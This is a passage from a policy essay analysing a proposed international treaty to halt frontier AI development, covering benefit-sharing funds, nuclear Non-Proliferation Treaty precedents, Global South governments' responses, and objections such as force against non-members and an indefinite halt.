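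Dennis and colleagues describe another source of money, a public fund that buys shares in AI companies and pays the dividends to other countries. They like it because the fund would grow with AI's effect on jobs and inequality. Under a halt, that link would work against the recipients, because share prices would probably fall as soon as the treaty was announced, just when its sponsors needed money to persuade countries to join.

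That leaves governments, which could pay from general taxation or put a levy on the chips that a treaty would track anyway. If buyers spent $300 billion a year on AI chips, a 2% levy would raise $6 billion. It would be fairly easy to collect, because the treaty's technical body would know about every sale. But Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council limit annual AI chip production to stop countries from stockpiling, so a stricter halt would raise less money.

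### What the MIRI Agreement offers

The MIRI Agreement contains no fund and mainly offers access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on that of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties. Their version uses the phrase "seeking to preserve access" to the benefits of AI. Preserving access helps countries that already have it but doesn't commit anyone to extending it to the rest.

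Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but they would need the unanimous consent of the Executive Council to buy chipmaking equipment. The council would consider whether the buyer might later leave the treaty, so it could refuse a country that hoped to build up its own chip industry, even if that country had kept every rule.

Outsiders would lose much more. They could not normally buy AI chips, and they would need authorisation to buy other chips made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, including the main processors in modern phones and laptops. Scher and colleagues say that members could also stop outsiders from renting AI chips or using AI models over the internet.

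MIRI describes permission to own and use AI chips under supervision as a "positive incentive" to join its proposed treaty. But most countries can buy these chips now, so the treaty would take away access and then offer some of it back. Dennis and colleagues give almost exactly this as an example of coercion, in which leading states restrict a technology that would have spread through trade and then relax the restriction in exchange for concessions. MIRI can answer that the restriction has a safety purpose and that the leading countries would accept limits too. That may justify the restriction, but returning some access still wouldn't compensate countries for accepting it.

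### Atoms for Peace and the nuclear treaty

Advocates who want to offer more usually look to the nuclear bargain. President Eisenhower proposed its first version, Atoms for Peace, in a speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. Countries with nuclear material would give some of it to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957. It never became the uranium bank Eisenhower described, and most help went directly between governments. The United States and the Soviet Union supplied dozens of countries with research reactors.

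The NPT, which came into force in 1970, turned the idea into a treaty that now has about 190 members. Five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being. All other members promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they received two promises:

- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Members that are able to must help others develop it, through the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.
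- Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

A halt would need a counterpart to Article IV, in the form of shared chips, models and money, and one to Article VI, in the form of a promise by the leading countries to limit themselves as well as everyone else. The MIRI Agreement is stronger than the NPT on the second point because its ceiling on new training would bind the United States and China from the first day, though they would keep the powerful models they had already trained.

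### What the nuclear powers delivered

The IAEA has run a technical cooperation programme for decades. In the early 2020s, the programme served about 150 countries and territories, and the agency's members set a target of just over €90 million a year for its main fund, or roughly €600,000 per recipient. Some donors give extra for particular projects. Much of the work has little to do with electricity, such as helping hospitals treat cancer with radiation and helping farmers control insect pests by releasing sterilised males.

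These projects are useful, but the way members fund them shows that inspections come first. Contributions to technical cooperation are voluntary, while the inspections that verify the non-nuclear states' side of the bargain are funded mainly from the IAEA's regular budget, to which every member must contribute. An AI treaty could easily repeat this arrangement by requiring members to fund inspectors and leaving everything else to donations.

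Export controls also narrowed the promise of Article IV. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they may sell and to whom. The group has been especially strict about technology for enriching uranium and for extracting plutonium from used fuel. Most NPT members don't belong to the group, but its rules limit how far they can exercise their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy.

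In 2008, after pressure from the United States, the suppliers' group made an exception for India itself and allowed its members to sell India civilian nuclear technology. In return, India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspection but not its military ones. India has never joined the NPT and kept its weapons, yet it received much of what the treaty had promised to countries that joined. Members of an AI treaty would be tempted to make similar exceptions whenever a large country stayed out and the great powers wanted good relations with it.

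Progress on nuclear disarmament has been mixed. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, mainly because the United States and Russia dismantled old ones after the Cold War. But all the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals, and China is quickly enlarging its own. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

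Nobody can force the nuclear powers to do more, so the rewards in the bargain depend mostly on goodwill. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear bombs, took the matter to the International Court of Justice in 2014. In 2016 the court dismissed the three cases that had gone ahead, against Britain, India and Pakistan, without ruling on whether those countries had broken their obligations. The restraint in the bargain does have an enforcement system, through which the UN Security Council has imposed heavy sanctions on Iran and North Korea over their nuclear programmes.

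North Korea also shows how a direct payment for a halt can fail. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for two power reactors, which a group led by the United States would build by a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the reactors were running. The plutonium freeze held for about eight years. But Congress disliked paying, oil shipments often came late, and builders poured the first concrete for the reactors only in 2002. That autumn the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the deal collapsed. Each side had reason to claim that the other had cheated. Neither reactor was finished, and North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

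### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

Donors also worry that generous help may defeat its purpose. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested this in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). He used more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to compare countries that had received help with those that had not, allowing for differences such as wealth and military threats. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed. The effect was strongest for countries facing serious security threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training in nuclear engineering, seemed to raise the risk, because it gave a country people and experience that it could later use for weapons.

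In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own assistance programme. They separated projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that produce and process reactor fuel, from projects in fields such as medicine and farming. They found that since the early 1970s, countries that received help with the fuel cycle had been more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

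Neither study could assign aid at random. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian nuclear help, so the ambition may have caused the aid. Fuhrmann used statistical methods meant to deal with this, but they cannot detect leaders' secret intentions. Very few countries have ever sought the bomb, so a handful of cases can change the result. Most recipients of civilian help never tried to build a bomb.

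Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) focuses instead on "sensitive" assistance, such as help with bomb designs or with plants that produce weapons material, and finds that countries receiving it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that civilian programmes add to a country's technical capacity to build weapons but also create political obstacles to doing so. They make a secret weapons programme easier to detect, and they give the country more to lose from sanctions, because it depends on foreign fuel and parts.

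These studies support giving some kinds of help much more freely than others. Subsidised access to a medical model, like a radiotherapy machine, teaches its user little about building the dangerous version of the technology. Large clusters of chips and training in how to build frontier models are closer to the nuclear fuel cycle. If Miller is right, dependence can also stabilise a treaty, because a country that runs its hospitals on foreign AI would think carefully before breaking the rules. But Dennis and colleagues fear that powerful states will exploit this dependence. A country that wants independence will therefore find the safest forms of benefit-sharing the least attractive.

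### A reactor without enrichment, and AI without the frontier

The nuclear bargain offers most countries nuclear power without the dangerous steps of enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. A power station needs enriched uranium, but its owner can buy the fuel. The United Arab Emirates promised the United States in 2009 that it would do neither. A South Korean company then built it four reactors, which now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. That electricity is worth as much as electricity generated in France, which enriches uranium and has nuclear weapons.

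AI would also be useful at a fixed level of capability. Dennis and colleagues note that most people don't need to develop a model to benefit from one, and that simpler tools for health, farming and public services carry fewer risks than general-purpose systems. Countries could also adapt existing models within MIRI's limits. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word piece. A run of 10^22 FLOP, the most the treaty would allow without approval, could train an existing model with 70 billion parameters on about 24 billion tokens (10^22 / (6 × 7 × 10^10)). That is more digital text than exists in many African languages. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s could complete a run of this size in about a week using faster, lower-precision arithmetic.

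Some of this benefit is already out of the donors' control. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not stop people from using models whose weights are already public. A country can download such a model without joining the treaty and keep it for good, which makes it more like a finished reactor than a fuel contract. The treaty's sponsors could still withhold the chips needed to run it on a large scale.

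The comparison is weaker on what countries give up. A country that renounces nuclear weapons can still have as much nuclear electricity as it can afford, because the two are different products. With AI, the forbidden system is a more capable version of the permitted one. The same progress that might lead to superintelligence might also produce better medicines, cheaper teaching and faster growth. O'Keefe similarly points out that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Poor countries that joined a halt would give up some of the technology's most valuable civilian uses, although nobody knows how large the benefits would have been.

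One advantage of a worldwide halt over a scheme like Chips for Peace is that older models would keep more of their value. If a few countries keep building better AI, people using a model several generations old must compete with companies that have the newest one. A halt would stop the leaders from moving further ahead. If the leading companies also shared the stronger models they already had, a farmer or doctor in Ghana would be using something close to the best that anyone was allowed to train. A fund that paid for access to those models would therefore do more for fairness than one that paid for weaker copies.

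Most countries have also joined the NPT for reasons other than aid. They did not want a bomb or could not build one, and they wanted their neighbours to renounce it too. If governments became convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone, they might join a halt for similar reasons and ask for little in return. But a government that doubts the danger would see a halt mainly as the loss of a promising technology, and it would need much more in return.

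### Whether donors would keep paying

A country that gives up its right to develop advanced AI for decades needs payments that last as long. Governments have a poor record on long-term payments. In 1970 the United Nations set a target for wealthy countries to spend 0.7% of national income on development aid. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded it in 2023.

Aid has since fallen sharply. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that compiles the figures, put aid at about $212 billion in 2024, less than the year before. In mid-2025 it projected that aid would fall another 9 to 17% that year, to between $176 billion and $193 billion. The United States closed its development agency, USAID, and cancelled most of its programmes. Germany, France and Britain were also cutting their budgets, so recipients could not easily turn to another large donor.

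The Green Climate Fund is an even closer comparison, because it helps poorer countries pay for a global goal. Donors pledged about $10 billion to start it. The United States promised $3 billion in 2014 and another $3 billion in 2023. It had paid $2 billion when the Trump administration cancelled the remaining $4 billion in early 2025. Several European countries doubled their contributions in 2019, so some donors are reliable. But the United States would be one of the two leaders of a halt, and its payments have depended heavily on who was president.

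Writing a promise into law may not be enough. Britain made the 0.7% aid target a legal duty in 2015, cut its aid to 0.5% in 2021, and announced in 2025 that it would cut it again to 0.3%. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests stronger guarantees. Donors could put valuable assets in escrow and lose them if they broke the agreement. Both sides could also proceed in small, reversible steps, so that neither gave up much before the other had acted. A fund could pay out only its investment returns, but at a return of 4% a year, it would need $250 billion at the start to pay out $10 billion annually.

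According to the same post, such guarantees may stop working if one country gets so far ahead in AI that it can break any promise without consequences. A successful halt would prevent this, because nobody would build a system that gave its owner that much power. In this respect, a promise to share benefits is more believable under a halt than during a race.

However, the motive for sharing could weaken under a treaty. Much of today's interest in spreading AI abroad comes from competition between the United States and China, each of which offers technology partly to win allies and markets from the other. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) describes this competition as a major influence on who gets the benefits. If the two countries ran a treaty together, a smaller country would find it harder to play one against the other. It would have to secure its benefits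 before it gave up its chips, but the MIRI draft sets deadlines only for registering chips, not for delivering benefits.

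## How governments and critics in the Global South receive the offer

Few governments in the Global South, a loose term for more than 130 developing countries, have publicly accepted or rejected a halt. Their leaders talk more about access to AI and who writes the rules. Some have responded to calls for "pacing" frontier AI, but that word can mean anything from slower releases to a complete stop. Any prediction of how these countries would receive a treaty like the MIRI Agreement is therefore partly guesswork.

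### Governments on slowing AI

Pakistan has come closest to answering the advocates directly. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that his country took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), Dar argued that if a few countries set the pace and use restrictions to hold the others back, existing gaps will widen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion. He also said that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so a handful of companies or capitals should not decide how to manage them. He wanted UN forums open to every state to deal with these questions.

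The MIRI Agreement would meet only part of this demand. Its ceiling on training would bind the United States and China as well as Pakistan, but the US and Chinese governments would set it.

Nigeria was more hostile. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He granted that people could use AI to wage war, but stressed its potential in healthcare, education and farming. He was criticizing the habit of putting risk first, rather than any particular treaty. President Javier Milei of Argentina objected to regulation itself, arguing that it gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. His objection is close to the civil-liberties one, and a development fund would not answer it.

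Kenya and South Africa were more willing to accept international oversight. Both signed the declaration that Finland and Norway launched in September. The declaration suggests an international institution but not a halt. The text from the Finnish president also calls for governments to give every region access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan were not among the first signatories.

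The clearest conditional support for a pause comes from the Indian commentator Mithun MK (2026). In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, he criticises the declaration that the BRICS group of emerging economies adopted in New Delhi in September, because it recognised AI's risks but proposed no limits on frontier development. He wants India to open talks with the United States and China on a limited agreement. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, and governments would agree on capability thresholds that trigger more tests or a temporary halt. India would have to combine this with wider access, public-interest computing and local-language systems, since a pause alone would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy".

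Mithun MK also asks for a fixed review date. The MIRI Agreement could last for decades, and it would give India no set date to renegotiate.

### The summits in New Delhi, Geneva and Shanghai

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first of the international AI summits to take place in the Global South. The South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, wrote in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) that the summit showed how to put those countries' needs at the centre of the agenda. According to an article in Common Dreams, participating countries adopted the New Delhi Declaration, which calls for human-centred, inclusive and accessible AI. The article contrasts it with the Rome Declaration of July, in which more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, diplomats and other leaders called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI.

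The best evidence about governments' priorities comes from the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July with all 193 member states. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building here means help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions that a country needs for AI. The result covers rich governments as well as poor ones, and a ranking does not measure how much safety a government would give up for more capacity. It still suggests that advocates who open with the danger of extinction are leading with a concern that most other groups rank first but governments do not.

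The South Centre, in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. It warns that developing countries may come to depend on foreign AI, including systems that companies trained on those countries' own data. It asks for benefit-sharing and for developing countries to have a say in decisions now made by a few large economies. In his opening speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked both for wider access and for any agreement to put safety first (UN account, carried by allAfrica, 2026).

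A UN scientific panel told the dialogue that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. The panel traced the AI divide to countries' unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as to unequal access. Under that account, cheap subscriptions to foreign models would not be enough to close the divide, because they would not give a country influence over how AI develops. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but the UN has not yet authorised any later session.

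China used its World AI Conference in Shanghai, which opened on 17 July, to present itself as the partner of developing countries. President Xi Jinping said AI should be a symphony rather than one country's solo performance, according to *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), published on a Chinese state website. He proposed a framework of four principles: openness and shared benefit, security under human control, inclusion through learning among civilisations, and multilateral solidarity. Twenty-nine countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization.

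Delegates in Shanghai warned that a fragmented AI world could isolate emerging markets and concentrate advanced computing in rich economies (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). But participants in a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the new organisation was more about optics than clear commitments. Few African countries had joined. Participants also suggested that China had helped other countries build capacity mainly by releasing open models, rather than through diplomacy.

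A halt would limit this help. Anyone could keep using the Chinese models already released, but DeepSeek-R1 exceeds MIRI's ceiling, so its successors would be illegal. A poor country would give up a supply of free, steadily improving software in exchange for whatever the treaty's sponsors promised.

### The proposed UN fund

The UN has proposed a fund but has not yet created it. At the New Delhi summit, Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries, and set a target of $3 billion. In September, Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka of the Democratic Republic of Congo told the UN General Assembly that her government supported a capacity-building fund.

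Divided equally among 130 countries, $3 billion would come to about $23 million each. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 740 H100 chips and leave nothing for electricity or engineers. In an open race, 740 chips would do little to help a country catch up with companies that own hundreds of thousands. Under the MIRI Agreement, a country could use them to complete the largest legal training run in about 39 days at 40% of capacity, and no company could lawfully train anything bigger. A halt would therefore make a small fund more useful, but it would also give American and Chinese inspectors a say over nearly everything the recipients did with the chips.

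Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the September calls for pacing and capacity-building but said the situation required practical solutions. Paying into the fund would be one of the easier solutions.

### The dependency objection

Several critics think a generous offer could still leave the recipients dependent. Foreign Minister Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner of the Democratic Republic of Congo told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). She added that they should not just receive standards they had little part in writing. The Congolese government does want help, since its prime minister backed the UN fund in the same week, but it will not accept help as a substitute for making its own technology and having a say in the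 rules.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a cycle of dependency and exclusion. ("Global Majority" means the peoples of Africa, Asia and Latin America.) A country with few AI engineers, for example, buys foreign systems and gains little experience of building its own. Its diplomats then have less expertise to draw on when governments negotiate technical rules, and the rules suit the countries that already lead. Free access to a foreign model would not break this cycle, and might strengthen it by taking customers from local developers.

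Wiaterek and Snoeij object even to the word "benefit-sharing", because "sharing" can disguise dependence and "benefits" can hide the extraction that partly produces the profits. They expect the rivalry between the United States and China to keep shaping such schemes, much as rivalry shapes foreign aid. Recipients may have less room to manoeuvre than they do with aid, because middle powers supply a smaller share of AI than of aid.

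Wiaterek and Snoeij cite global health as a warning. Poorer countries supply genetic material for research but often get little of what the research produces, such as vaccines. In 2007, for example, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia feared it could not afford. Indonesia got a hearing because laboratories needed its samples, and four years later the organisation's members agreed that companies using such samples should provide some vaccines, medicines or money in return.

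Countries do not always have to choose between America and China. Kazakhstan signed up to China's new AI organisation in July, a month after joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare minerals. In September its president signed the declaration that Finland and Norway launched. But Tanner and colleagues report that, after Washington held up the release of Fable 5, many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. Belonging to both camps reduces a country's risk of losing all access, but either supplier can still cut it off.

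### Ownership, local capacity and bargaining power

Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest looking for "champions" with enough bargaining power to set terms for themselves and others. Their main candidate is India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025. India could demand both access to frontier systems and the means to develop them at home. They also want more research on regional alliances and on what benefit-sharing should achieve.

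A halt would leave India only some of this power. Companies that could no longer sell a better model each year would depend more on selling the ones they had, so a country with a large market could bargain hard over prices and local control. However, India could not legally train a frontier model of its own. Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar told the UN that each nation had a right to shape its AI ecosystem by developing "its own models", but the MIRI Agreement would allow India to do so only below the ceiling.

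South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo have minerals to bargain with, and both linked them to AI in their speeches in September. MIRI's proposed Executive Council could admit states with specific leverage over AI development, but cobalt gives Congo a weaker claim than ASML gives the Netherlands. Battery makers can switch to cobalt-free designs, while chipmakers have no substitute for ASML's most advanced machines.

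More detailed proposals came out of an Oxford workshop in September 2025 with experts from both the Global North and South. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) selected four for the India summit:

- A public AI infrastructure, modelled on India's digital payment system, would offer datasets, open models and software interfaces that any country could adapt. Indian supercomputers could host it, and its staff would train developers and officials from partner countries.
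- Researchers from the Global Majority would lead a review of the good and harm that AI does in their countries after companies deploy it.
- Patent pools and differentiated licences, which have widened access to medicines, would do the same for AI.
- Countries would form coalitions around shared needs, such as computing power or skills, instead of dividing into North and South.

Much of the public infrastructure would be compatible with MIRI's limits. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP, just below the level at which monitoring begins. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of the same size on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A public project could legally repeat that run, but only with approval from the treaty's inspectors. Plan A would be a bigger obstacle because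 it would ban the new open-weight models that the Oxford proposal relies on, although a member of the AI Futures Project has offered to drop that ban.

Local capacity also includes the ability to judge whether AI is safe. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reports the launch of a network for this purpose. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab said that organisations in the Global South could identify risks that laboratory tests miss, yet had little presence in international safety discussions. Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission pointed out that developers test most models only in English. If a treaty's technical body also tested only in English, it could approve a model for Nigeria without learning how it behaves in Hausa.

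### The "nuclear apartheid" argument

India made the best-known case against unequal restraint in 1998, after testing nuclear weapons that May. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, set it out in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had extended it indefinitely without setting a date for disarmament, which made the special status of its five nuclear powers permanent. Singh saw no reason why nuclear weapons, if they keep those five countries safe, should not do the same for India, which has China and Pakistan as neighbours. He argued that the world should either disarm without discrimination or recognise an equal right to security.

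Officials now make a similar case about AI in different terms. Jaishankar speaks of each nation's right to its own models, and Dar speaks of gatekeeping. Pakistan, like India, tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and has stayed out of the treaty. Mithun MK comes closest to Singh's complaint, because a pause would preserve the "hierarchy" he fears.

Governments and critics in the Global South already have an example in American policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies could buy the chips almost freely, most other countries, including India, faced limits, and adversaries were barred from buying them. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

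The comparison fits some halt proposals better than others. Under the MIRI Agreement, nobody could build superintelligence, so there would be no equivalent of the five recognised nuclear powers. The inequality would come from the vetoes and from the strong models that the leading countries had already trained. MAGIC, the proposed international laboratory, is much closer to what Singh attacked, because it would develop advanced AI while everyone else had to stop, and few members could see inside it.

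Singh also assumed that the forbidden technology protects whoever owns it. Advocates of a halt think superintelligence would endanger its owner along with everyone else. If they are right, India would lose no security by going without it. But a government that expects to control such a system will agree with Singh, and benefit-sharing is unlikely to persuade it to accept a halt.

### Why a halt might serve poorer countries

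The argument that a halt would serve poorer countries' own interests starts from the unequal division of AI's risks and rewards. According to *the perpetual technological cage*, a post explaining why its author signed a statement against superintelligence, everyone will share the risks but not the gains unless the whole world agrees to develop superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on development until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it.

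Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, explain why the risks might even fall more heavily on poorer countries. They consider AI that matches or exceeds people at economically valuable work, and describe six dangers:

| Danger | Why the Global South is more exposed |
|---|---|
| Economic decline | Many countries compete through cheap labour, and companies could automate call centres and factories and bring them home |
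| Deadlier wars | Armed conflict is more common, and AI could improve the weapons |
| Lasting dictatorship | Courts and regulators are often too weak or corrupt to stop abuse |
| Manipulation | People tend to trust AI more and, on average, have had less schooling |
| Cultural subordination | Developers train models mostly on Western data and values |
| Mass death from uncontrolled AI | Countries that gain least from the technology would die with the rest |

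Abungu and colleagues think national laws would offer little protection, because people can get around a block on foreign AI services, the data centres may be abroad, and few governments have the staff to enforce rules. They therefore want Global South countries to influence AI while companies are still developing it, through expert study groups, national policies and coalitions that put pressure on companies and Western governments. They do not ask for a halt, but a country that cannot keep the dangers out at its border has a strong reason to support limits in the places where AI is developed.

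A halt would address some of the six better than others. It might prevent the last one, and it would slow further losses of work. But Abungu and colleagues report that African governments, including Uganda's and Zimbabwe's, already use AI to watch journalists and political opponents, and the MIRI Agreement would leave today's models in service. Subsidised access could make this surveillance worse, because the secret police can use the same models as a health ministry.

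The economic side of the argument depends on how large the gain from AI is relative to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose more advanced AI would permanently raise a country's income by a fraction g, but has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that reduces income to nothing. Expected income rises only if (1 − p)(1 + g) is greater than 1, which means that p must be less than g / (1 + g). The IMF has estimated that AI could enlarge Sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4% over a decade. With a gain of that size, expected income rises only if the risk is below 3.8%. At the 10% risk that many experts give, the gain would have to exceed 11%. A country that buys AI from abroad might not expect a gain that large, though one whose companies own the AI might.

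Optimists can cite another forecast, from the World Bank, that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they close their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. If AI doubled a country's income, the same formula would justify any extinction risk below 50%. But both forecasts cover AI in general, and people would keep today's systems under a halt, so only the extra gain from more advanced AI should count. The formula also counts extinction only as lost income and leaves out the lives that faster growth would save in poor countries. Shettima's impatience with "paranoia" makes sense if he expects large gains and small risks.

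Poorer countries may also gain bargaining power over time. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* argues that international rules will probably come to depend on many of these countries, because AI is becoming cheaper to develop and knowledge of it is spreading. Including them early would make them more likely to cooperate later and less likely to form a rival coalition. As algorithms improve, more countries could break a halt, so there is reason to offer benefits to more of them in exchange for their consent.

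The same argument supports giving them a vote on when the halt ends. Under the MIRI Agreement, the United States and China could agree to resume development, which would again expose every other country to risks it had not accepted.

### Who accepts, who sets conditions and who refuses

None of the governments discussed above endorsed a halt at the UN in September. Most of their statements concern benefit-sharing or AI governance in general, and a government's demand for a role in either is weak evidence of whether it would accept a ban. A dash in the table means that the statements described here contain no position on that subject.

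| Voice | On a halt or slowdown | On benefit-sharing | On who should make the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| *the perpetual technological cage* | Accepts a prohibition | – | Global consensus |
| Mithun MK | Accepts on conditions: temporary, verified and paired with access | Wants public computing and local-language systems | Countries outside the frontier should have a say |
| Pakistan | Open to pacing, on condition that it does not exclude others | Wants equitable access | UN forums open to all states |
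| Nigeria | Rejects putting risk first | – | – |
| Argentina | Rejects pre-emptive regulation | – | Opposes government control of innovation |
| India | – | Wants to develop its own models | Each nation should shape its own AI |
| DR Congo | – | Accepts a fund, but not the role of mere user | Developing countries should help write standards |
| Bangladesh | – | Asks for technology transfer, skills and affordable access | – |
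| Kenya | – | Wants access to expertise and evaluation | Supports exploring an international institution |
| South Africa | – | Wants more technological development in Africa | Africa should help shape the rules |
| Barbados | – | – | Every state should help shape the rules |
| South Centre | – | Accepts, if all countries benefit | Not a handful of large economies alone |
| Wiaterek and Snoeij | – | Accept on conditions: it must make recipients more independent | Stronger bargaining by Global Majority countries |
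| Abungu and colleagues | Want influence over development, without asking for a halt | – | Coalitions to press companies and Western governments |

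## Objections that privacy and payment do not address

Several objections would remain even if the chips leaked nothing, the agency treated every country fairly and the donors paid in full. Governments could still attack a data centre in a country that had never joined the treaty. The halt could last for generations, delay new medicines, or collapse at a dangerous moment. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is dangerous would still see no reason to accept a halt.

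### Force against countries that never signed

One hidden project could defeat a halt, so the MIRI Agreement also covers non-members. According to MIRI's summary, Article I would require members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against development in states that had not signed. Under Article XII, members could also use sabotage and military strikes against non-members, including states that had left the treaty, given credible evidence that they were building superintelligence or about to start.

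Scher and colleagues set several limits on such attacks:

- Attacks must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, members would first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- Attackers must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
- Nobody may use an attack to take territory or resources, or to change a government.
- Attackers must explain publicly, as soon as security permits, what they are targeting, why, and what would make them stop.
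- Attacks must end once the threat is over.

The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes.

These limits don't solve the problem of consent, because a treaty normally creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it. Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but that promise would not bind a state outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers responses to an armed attack. Many governments also accept the use of force to stop an imminent attack. The case for attacking a training run is much weaker, because its owners may intend no harm and nobody can be sure what the finished system would do.

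The precedents for attacking a country that has not joined a treaty are weaker than they look. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. But Iran and Iraq had both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Security Council had ordered Iraq to disarm. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and the treaty gives nobody a right to bomb them. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

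Advocates can answer that a country building superintelligence would be endangering everyone else without their consent. Scher and colleagues add that states would act against such a threat with or without a treaty, so written rules can at least deter outsiders and restrain attackers. If superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, this is a good reply to a country that claims a right to be left alone. But it doesn't settle who should judge the evidence. The attacker would judge it before acting, without giving the target a hearing. An independent panel could examine the evidence when the case is not urgent, but the draft does not create one.

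Members would also probably treat outsiders unequally. An air strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war, so Article XII would mainly threaten countries that cannot retaliate.

### The danger of a permanent halt

The MIRI Agreement would have no end date, which strengthens an objection that the AI researcher Nora Belrose raised in 2023. Belrose thinks governments are unlikely to achieve a worldwide pause. If they did, Belrose argues, the global institutions that enforced it would make permanent tyranny more likely, which would be an existential catastrophe, as extinction would be.

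For the details, Belrose refers readers to Matthew Barnett, who argued against indefinite pauses in the same debate. Barnett argues that the reward for breaking a pause could be huge, since a country that developed advanced AI alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, where the reward for refusing to cooperate is far smaller, so Barnett expects a long pause would probably need a world government.

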